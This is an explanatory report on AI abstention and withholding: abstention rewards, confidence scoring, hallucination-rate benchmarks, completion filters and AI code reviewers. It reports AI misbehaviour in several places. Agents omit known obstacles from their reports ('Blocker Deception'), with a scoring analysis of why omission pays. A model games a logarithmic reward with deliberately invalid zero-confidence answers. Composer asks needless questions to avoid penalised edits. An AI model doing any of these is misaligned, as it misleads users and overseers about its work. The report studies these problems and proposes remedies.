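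According to *KARL* (2026), training with fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can lead a model to abstain on everything. The cause is a common step in which the training program rescales the rewards for each question to have the same spread. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, six wrong and two abstentions. After rescaling, each abstention scores +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. These scores would be the same if the developers cut the reward for abstaining to −0.9, or to any other value above −1, so the model would be pushed equally hard towards abstaining.

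Sets of attempts in which every attempt was either wrong or an abstention most influenced what the model learned about abstaining. Once the model abstains every time, all its attempts earn the same reward, so it has nothing left to learn from. The results in *TruthRL* and *KARL* are compatible if the outcome depends on how hard the training questions are. A model that is sometimes right is still sometimes rewarded for answering, while one that is nearly always wrong learns that abstaining is safe before it learns any answers.

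### Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

A three-way reward builds one threshold into the model. If developers train it to answer above 50%, a user who needs 90% can't tell a 55% answer from a 95% one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to answer and state its confidence, q. The reward is

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a stated probability was from what happened.

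Take a model with an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| What the model does | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-way reward:** answers | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |
| **Three-way reward:** abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Confidence reward:** answers, "60% sure" | +0.84 | −0.36 | +0.36 |
| **Confidence reward:** answers, "90% sure" | +0.99 | −0.81 | +0.27 |
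| **Confidence reward:** answers, "30% sure" | +0.51 | −0.09 | +0.27 |

Under the three-way reward, the model should answer, and the user sees a bare statement. Under the confidence reward, it does best by giving the true figure of 60%. This holds for any probability, because the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²,

which is highest when q equals p. Someone playing a quiz could then see every answer above 50%, and someone filling in a tax return only those above 90%, without any retraining. An app could apply the threshold automatically, so that users wouldn't have to interpret the number.

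The p² also matters because it gives the model an incentive to find the best answer as well as to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues tested a reward without this incentive on a small artificial task, replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score, which also rewards honest probabilities. The model soon learned to give an invalid answer almost every time and state a confidence of zero. Its calibration was nearly perfect, but its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and the expected calibration error was only 2 percentage points.

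A calculation with natural logarithms shows why the model stopped trying to answer correctly. Under the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 34% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Under the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.34², or about +0.12, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the results differ because the Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

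The artificial task shows that the choice of formula matters, but it provides little evidence about how well calibrated a chatbot would be on its users' questions. A three-way reward is enough for a service whose mistakes are all about equally harmful. Stated confidence is better for a general chatbot, whose makers can't know how much a mistake would harm each user, provided that the numbers stay accurate outside training.

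### Questions with no right answer

Some questions have no correct answer because they assume something false. Marie Curie won only two Nobel Prizes, so a model asked "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" should decline to give a date, whatever the confidence target.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details, or unknown, subjective or outdated answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step, which had greatly improved their results on hard problems, made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on.

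A likely explanation is that developers usually train reasoning on problems with a correct answer that a computer can check. Abstaining is never the best response to such problems, so the model gets a lot of practice at answering and none at recognizing when a problem has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but their answers often don't reflect this. If that is right, developers have a signal to train on but still need to get the models to act on it.

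Both results come from 2025 models, which are now well behind the best. But the open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 also answered most of the questions that lacked a key detail.

Nahar and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI playing a fictional person made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering. Users accepted the made-up answer in more than half of those cases.

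### How often current models guess

The research company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three results for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores abstentions, which is the same as Kalai and colleagues' scoring at a 50% target. The third is what the company calls the hallucination rate:

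wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and at 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows what these rates would mean if each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly.

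| | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 60 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 60 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 60 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 3% |

A user of the first model would see about 15 times as many false answers as a user of the last, although both models would contain the same amount of knowledge.

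Developers can change this rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that a later release can lose part of such a gain.

#### Why the rate can mislead

A model's hallucination rate can fall without the model making fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate, measured as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 20/40, or 50%. If its developers make it abstain more often, and it also declines 20 of the questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 20/60, or 33%, even though it still makes 20 errors and gives 20 fewer correct answers.

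Those 20 are wrongful abstentions, questions that the model declined but would have answered correctly. The three published figures do not count them, because they look the same as declined questions that the model would have got wrong. One way to estimate them is to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. A model that never answered anything would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis reported that in September the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, 1%, belonged to a very small model.

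For this reason, the comparison has to include accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon has nearly three times Argon's hallucination rate, but it answers 58% of questions correctly, compared with 48% for Argon. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply an accuracy of about 65%. These figures give a rough estimate of how the three models would score per 100 questions under each of Kalai and colleagues' penalties.

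| Penalty for an error | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 (50% target) | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 (75% target) | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 (90% target) | −91 | 16 | 29 |

The row for a penalty of 1 contains the published net scores, and the other rows are calculated. Claude Opus 5.5 comes first when errors carry no penalty, Carbon when the penalty is 1 (an error cancels out a right answer), and Argon when the penalty is 9. At a penalty of 3, the two Gemini models' scores are too close to rank, given the rounding. The calculation assumes the models behave the same way at every penalty. A model that could follow a stated target would decline more questions as the penalty rose, and Claude Opus 5.5 might then lose far fewer points at the highest penalties.

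Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index of model intelligence. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because a well-known ranking now includes a test whose results separate wrong guesses from abstentions.

### When an agent leaves out what went wrong

AI systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and then report what they did. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. People who use the models through other software may not see the same improvement unless its developers add similar instructions.

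Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent could partially abstain by reporting the total for the other 11 months and saying that March is missing. If it instead presents that total as the full year's sales, the manager gets a wrong number and has no reason to check it.

In an omission like this, the agent silently withholds a fact it has every reason to be confident about. It tried to open the file and failed, so it had strong evidence that the file was missing. A confidence threshold would not help, because it filters out doubtful claims and the omitted statement is almost certainly true. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles".

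The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report, covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". The problem may have a simpler cause than the intention to mislead that the heading suggests. OpenAI promotes both models as using fewer words to do the same work, and a model that learns to write shorter reports may leave out awkward details. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Either cause misleads the manager, but the remedy may differ. Asking for a list of everything that failed should work well if the cause is brevity, but less well if it is deception.

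Scoring may encourage omissions as it encourages guesses, and the problem is harder to fix because a grader has to notice what is missing. With a factual question, the grader has the right answer and can catch every error. With a long report, the grader may catch only some omissions. Suppose a report that looks complete earns 1 point, an omission that the grader catches costs 1, and an honest account of the obstacle earns half a point. If the grader catches a share d of omissions, leaving out the obstacle earns an average of

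(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d.

This is more than half a point whenever d is below 25%. If an honest account earns nothing, as under ordinary benchmark scoring, omission scores higher until the grader catches half of all cases. Developers can make honesty the better choice by giving more credit for reporting obstacles, penalising omissions more heavily or checking reports against a log of what the agent did. The log is especially useful because it records the failed attempt to open the March file whether or not the agent mentions it.

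## Coding tools that hold back weak suggestions and warnings

The makers of coding tools design them to withhold weak outputs. Code completion tools hide a guess at the programmer's next lines when the programmer is unlikely to want it, and automated code reviewers leave out a warning about a possible bug when the evidence is weak. Both usually do this without telling the programmer. Programmers who get no completion just keep typing, but they may take the absence of a warning to mean that the code is sound.

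### Predicting which suggestions programmers will reject

A completion tool shows a suggestion in grey text after the cursor when the programmer pauses. The programmer can accept it with a keystroke or reject it by continuing to type. Reading the suggestion takes time either way.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when that time is well spent. Let a be the chance that the programmer accepts, V the time to read the suggestion, L the wait for it, W the time to write the code by hand and E the time to edit an accepted suggestion. If a rejected suggestion leaves the writing time unchanged, showing it saves

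a(W − E) − V − L,

which is positive when a > (V + L)/(W − E). With 5 seconds to read, 1 to wait, 40 to write and 10 to edit, the tool should show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 6/30, or 20%.

In practice, the researchers could not estimate these times. Their best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variation, so they predicted only whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Their data came from 535 people at Microsoft who wrote Python with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. Over two weeks, Copilot showed these programmers about 169,000 suggestions, and they accepted roughly a fifth.

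The filter had two stages. Before Copilot generated a suggestion, one model checked the code and the programmer's recent actions. If these were enough to rule out a suggestion, as when the programmer had just rejected 30 in a row, Copilot didn't generate one. Otherwise it did, and a second model also used the suggestion's text, its length and Copilot's confidence in it to determine whether to show it.

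The table applies the results to 1,000 suggestions, of which programmers would have accepted 225.

| | Hidden | Would have been rejected | Would have been accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious setting | 253 | 240 (94.7%) | 13 |
| Bolder setting | 529 | 483 (91.3%) | 46 |

Hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time. The setting that hides more suggestions removes over half of them, but also loses a fifth of the useful ones. Programmers would accept 179 of the 471 that remain, or 38%. The paper reports 45.6% because its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.

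These figures come from old records, and no programmer in the study used the filter, so the study does not show whether the filter would have helped anyone finish sooner. A rejected suggestion may also have been useful, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals what the filter has hidden. They also report that GitHub has since built a minimal version of their filter into Copilot.

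Programmers may reject a suggestion for reasons that have little to do with the suggestion itself. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. Predictions of acceptance were right 84% of the time with those labels and 62% without them. Copilot cannot detect what the programmer is doing, so a filter trained on its records may classify good suggestions as bad if programmers rejected them because they came at a bad moment.

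### How Cursor trained its model on users' responses

In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, dispensed with a separate filter and trained its completion model, Tab, to make the choice itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

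0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Under the threshold rule, a gain of 0.75 and a loss of 0.25 mean that a suggestion is worth showing when p is above 25%. Showing a suggestion with a p of 40% gains 0.15 on average, and showing one with a p of 10% loses 0.15. An older Copilot filter, which the programmer Parth Thakkar described in 2022, hid suggestions that scored below 15%.

Cursor repeatedly released a version of the model, collected users' responses and adjusted the model. Rolling out each version and gathering its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. More than 400 million requests a day gave Cursor plenty of responses to learn from.

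The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative to the old figures, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, so users would spend much less attention on suggestions they don't want. Jackson and colleagues do not separate the benefit of withholding bad suggestions from that of writing better ones, and they give no figures for how quickly or how well people worked.

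Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size. This is useful because the first few characters of a solution are more likely to be right than the whole, so a model that maximises acceptance can learn to offer very short suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues used their acceptance model to choose how much of a correct solution to show on 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the model gave its highest score to the first fifth or less of the solution text on more than 60 problems, and to a single token (a word or fragment) on at least 40. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that Copilot's original focus on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions.

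### Missed bugs and invented ones

Automated code review tools read a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, and comment on possible bugs. Precision is the share of their warnings that are right, and recall is the share of all the bugs in the change that they find.

Neither recall (the share of bugs a review tool finds) nor precision (the share of its comments that are correct) means much alone. A tool that flags every line has perfect recall. Under the scoring system that OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes, a tool that never comments has perfect precision, even though it finds no bugs.

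Recall is hard to measure because someone has to know which bugs are there. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques of code. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

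CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the planted bug and a false one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + k × number of problems highlighted.

A larger k selects longer critiques, which leave out fewer real problems but include more false ones. The developers can therefore change the balance by adjusting k, without retraining the model. They did not know which balance was best, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

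Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. On planted bugs, their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. This supports showing doubtful warnings to people who have time to check them. However, the contractors were paid to examine a short piece of code, while a working programmer may have a dozen pull requests waiting and less time to check each warning.

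### Why OpenAI chose fewer warnings

For the reviewer it built into its coding agent Codex, OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people bypass a safety tool that is slow or noisy, so a reviewer that finds more bugs in the laboratory may prevent fewer in use. They weigh a warning as

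P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Even a correct warning may waste more time than it saves, such as one about a spelling mistake in a comment in a private research notebook.

OpenAI lets software that checks code during a model's training raise many more false alarms than software that checks code for people, because no person has to read each warning during training. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both jobs.

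By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change. These figures suggest that programmers find many of the warnings worth acting on, but they don't cover bugs that the reviewer withheld or overlooked. OpenAI did measure recall, but only on problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found, so the test set could not include anything that version had missed.

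Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. The prescribing experiment supports this worry, since students missed more errors when the system gave no warning than when they had no system. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, which would count against it, but gives no numbers.

### Rank, verify or hide

Newer AI code reviewers often use several agents to look for bugs and a later step to decide which findings people see. In the system announced in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), agents search in parallel, then the system verifies their findings and ranks those that pass by severity. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the actual error rate may be higher because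 engineers may ignore wrong comments without marking them.

Several of Anthropic's tools let users choose how much to withhold. According to Anthropic's product guide, *Code Review*, the version that runs on a programmer's own computer reports only its most confident findings at low effort settings and adds less certain ones at high settings. The guide's sample instructions limit minor comments to five and require a count of the rest, so users know how many were withheld. A separate plug-in, Anthropic's *code-review*, scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those scoring at least 80.

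*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of such tools, covering more than 500,000 pull requests from public projects. It counts a suggestion as right if the developer then acted on it. To measure recall, it takes the problems developers fixed after the review and calculates the share that the tool had pointed out. The table gives results for four tools in March and April 2026. The approximate figures are calculated from the tools' other published scores.

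| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic Dev AI | 75.5% | 46.6% |
| Greptile | 72.6% | about 37% |
| Claude | about 60% | 46.0% |
| CodeRabbit | about 55% | 49.9% |

Greptile and CodeRabbit illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed bugs, but Cubic beats Claude on both measures, so a team can sometimes get fewer false alarms without missing more bugs. Two of the paper's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks, including Greptile.

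Scores from different tests are not comparable. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) matched reviewers' comments against a fixed list of 1,505 and got much lower figures. Its own system had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. Two versions of Claude Code had a higher recall, 23% to 29%, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched the list. A comment about a real bug counts as a false alarm if the bug is missing from such a list. Zhang and colleagues examined a list that experts had compiled for 50 pull requests and found that it lacked 41 concerns that at least three kinds of tool had raised independently.

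The underlying models also differ in how many problems they catch and how many of their comments are useful. In tests by CodeRabbit, which sells one of the tools, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known problems, and 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Anthropic's Opus 5 caught fewer problems, but a larger share of its comments were useful. A company can build a precise product on a model like Sol if a later step removes the weak comments.

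Where the filtering happens also determines whether anyone can check it. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Anthropic's prompting advice, warns that Claude Opus 4.7, if told to report only serious problems, may leave out bugs it has found. The site recommends asking for every finding, including uncertain ones. If a separate step then filters them, the developers have a record of what it removed.

### When a loose filter is better

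An AI code reviewer might identify 100 possible bugs, 10 of them real. A strict filter would post 8 warnings, and a loose one would post 45. A programmer would spend 10 minutes on each false alarm.

| | Strict filter | Loose filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 2 | 36 |
| Precision | 75% | 20% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Time lost to false alarms | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
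| Total cost if a missed bug costs 1 hour | 4 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours |
| Total cost if a missed bug costs 5 hours | 20 hours 20 minutes | 11 hours |

The loose filter catches 3 more bugs but adds 34 false alarms, which take 340 minutes to dismiss. It is better when a missed bug leads to more than 340/3, or about 113, minutes of extra work. If a programmer can dismiss a false alarm in 2 minutes instead of 10, the break-even point falls to about 23 minutes.

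But most bugs are not serious. If only one real bug in ten matters and the others lose the team no time, the three extra bugs include an average of 0.3 serious ones. The loose filter is then better only if missing a serious bug loses the team more than about 19 hours. A fault that locks customers out of their accounts could easily lose them that much time, while one in a throwaway script would not. OpenAI lets developers set different review instructions for different parts of a project, so a team could use a loose filter for its login code and a strict one elsewhere.

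The calculation also assumes that programmers read the 45th warning as carefully as the first. If four warnings in five are wrong and programmers begin to skim, they may overlook a third of the real bugs reported. They would then fix 6 bugs with the loose filter, the same number as with the strict one, and waste more time. This is the strongest reason for OpenAI's choice, but its post includes no experiment on how attention falls as false alarms increase.

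### What users' responses leave out

Cursor trains Tab on whether users accept or reject its suggestions, and Anthropic uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to tune its code reviewer. These responses are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to which suggestions and warnings a tool should hide.

One problem with judging outputs by how developers respond is that developers accept some wrong outputs and ignore some right ones. A programmer may accept a completion that contains a bug, or accept it and then rewrite it. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code, and reports that a new model raised that number by 20%, but bugs can stay in the code too. In review, *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit or closing a discussion does not establish that the author has repaired the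 fault. A developer may also agree with a warning but postpone the fix, and CodeReviewBench scores that warning as a false alarm. Experts who judged 150 comments for that benchmark without seeing the developers' responses considered 60.7% of them to be about real problems. The tools they rated as more accurate tended to be those whose suggestions developers acted on more often (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools), so developers' actions are a useful but far from exact measure of accuracy.

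A model can also learn to avoid rejection without becoming more helpful. According to daily.dev's summary of a later post by Cursor, the company trained its coding agent Composer on users' responses, and Composer learned to ask unnecessary questions to put off making edits, since an edit could be penalized.

Rare but serious warnings are especially easy to lose. A rule that hides anything with less than a 25% chance of acceptance would remove a type of security warning that is right 3% of the time. But if a missed fault takes up 40 hours of work and a false alarm takes up 10 minutes, showing each warning saves an average of 0.03 × 2,400 − 0.97 × 10, or about 62 minutes. Users' ratings would not reveal this benefit quickly, because someone who saw 30 of these warnings would have a 40% chance of finding them all wrong. Weighting responses by severity would help if the tool can judge severity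 before anyone has confirmed the bug.

The hardest problem to fix is that users can't respond to outputs they never see. Mozannar and colleagues could train their filter because Copilot had shown programmers the suggestions. Once a filter is running, it produces no evidence about the suggestions it wrongly hides. Suppose it estimates that programmers accept 10% of suggestions in the language Rust, and hides them all. If a better model would raise the true rate to 40%, the estimate stays at 10% because nobody sees the improved suggestions. When the filter overestimates suggestions and shows them, users reject them, and those rejections correct the estimate. Over time, a filter trained only on responses to what it shows will therefore tend to hide too much.

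### Showing a random share of what the filter would hide

Developers can recover the missing evidence by letting a small random share of rejected outputs through. For a completion tool that hides 10,000 suggestions a day, it might work like this:

1. The tool shows each suggestion that it would have hidden with a probability of 2%, so that users see about 200 of them. They look like any other suggestion, since a label could change how people respond.
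2. It records which ones users accept. Say they accept 30.
3. It counts each acceptance 50 times (1/0.02), because each displayed suggestion stands for 50 hidden ones. The filter is therefore hiding about 1,500 suggestions a day that users would accept, or 15% of the total. With a sample of 200, the true share is probably between 10% and 20%.
4. It breaks the results down by type. If users accepted 12 of the 20 Rust suggestions in the sample, the filter is wrong about Rust and the developers should retrain it.

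Across all users, the 170 unwanted suggestions take about 14 minutes a day, at 5 seconds each. A tool that sometimes decides whether to withhold a suggestion before generating it, as the two-stage Copilot filter did, must also generate a random share of the suggestions it would have skipped.

Cursor's training method similarly relies on the model behaving partly at random, so Tab can sometimes show a suggestion it would usually withhold. Jackson and colleagues do not report how often this happens. If training makes the chance of showing some type of suggestion very small, Cursor gets almost no evidence about that type. A fixed minimum chance of showing it, such as 2%, would prevent this.

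Random display works less well for rare bugs. If a tool hides 1,000 warnings, of which 3% are correct, and shows 50 of them at random, there is about a 22% chance that none of the 50 is correct. The tool's developers could sample more heavily from warnings that would be serious if true, or pay experts to check hidden warnings so that programmers don't have to. They could also plant known bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did, and count how many warnings about them the filter removes, although planted bugs may differ from natural ones.

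Even a large sample of acceptances does not measure whether showing an output improved the code. To measure that, developers would have to show or hide borderline warnings at random across pull requests, then compare how often each group later needed a repair.
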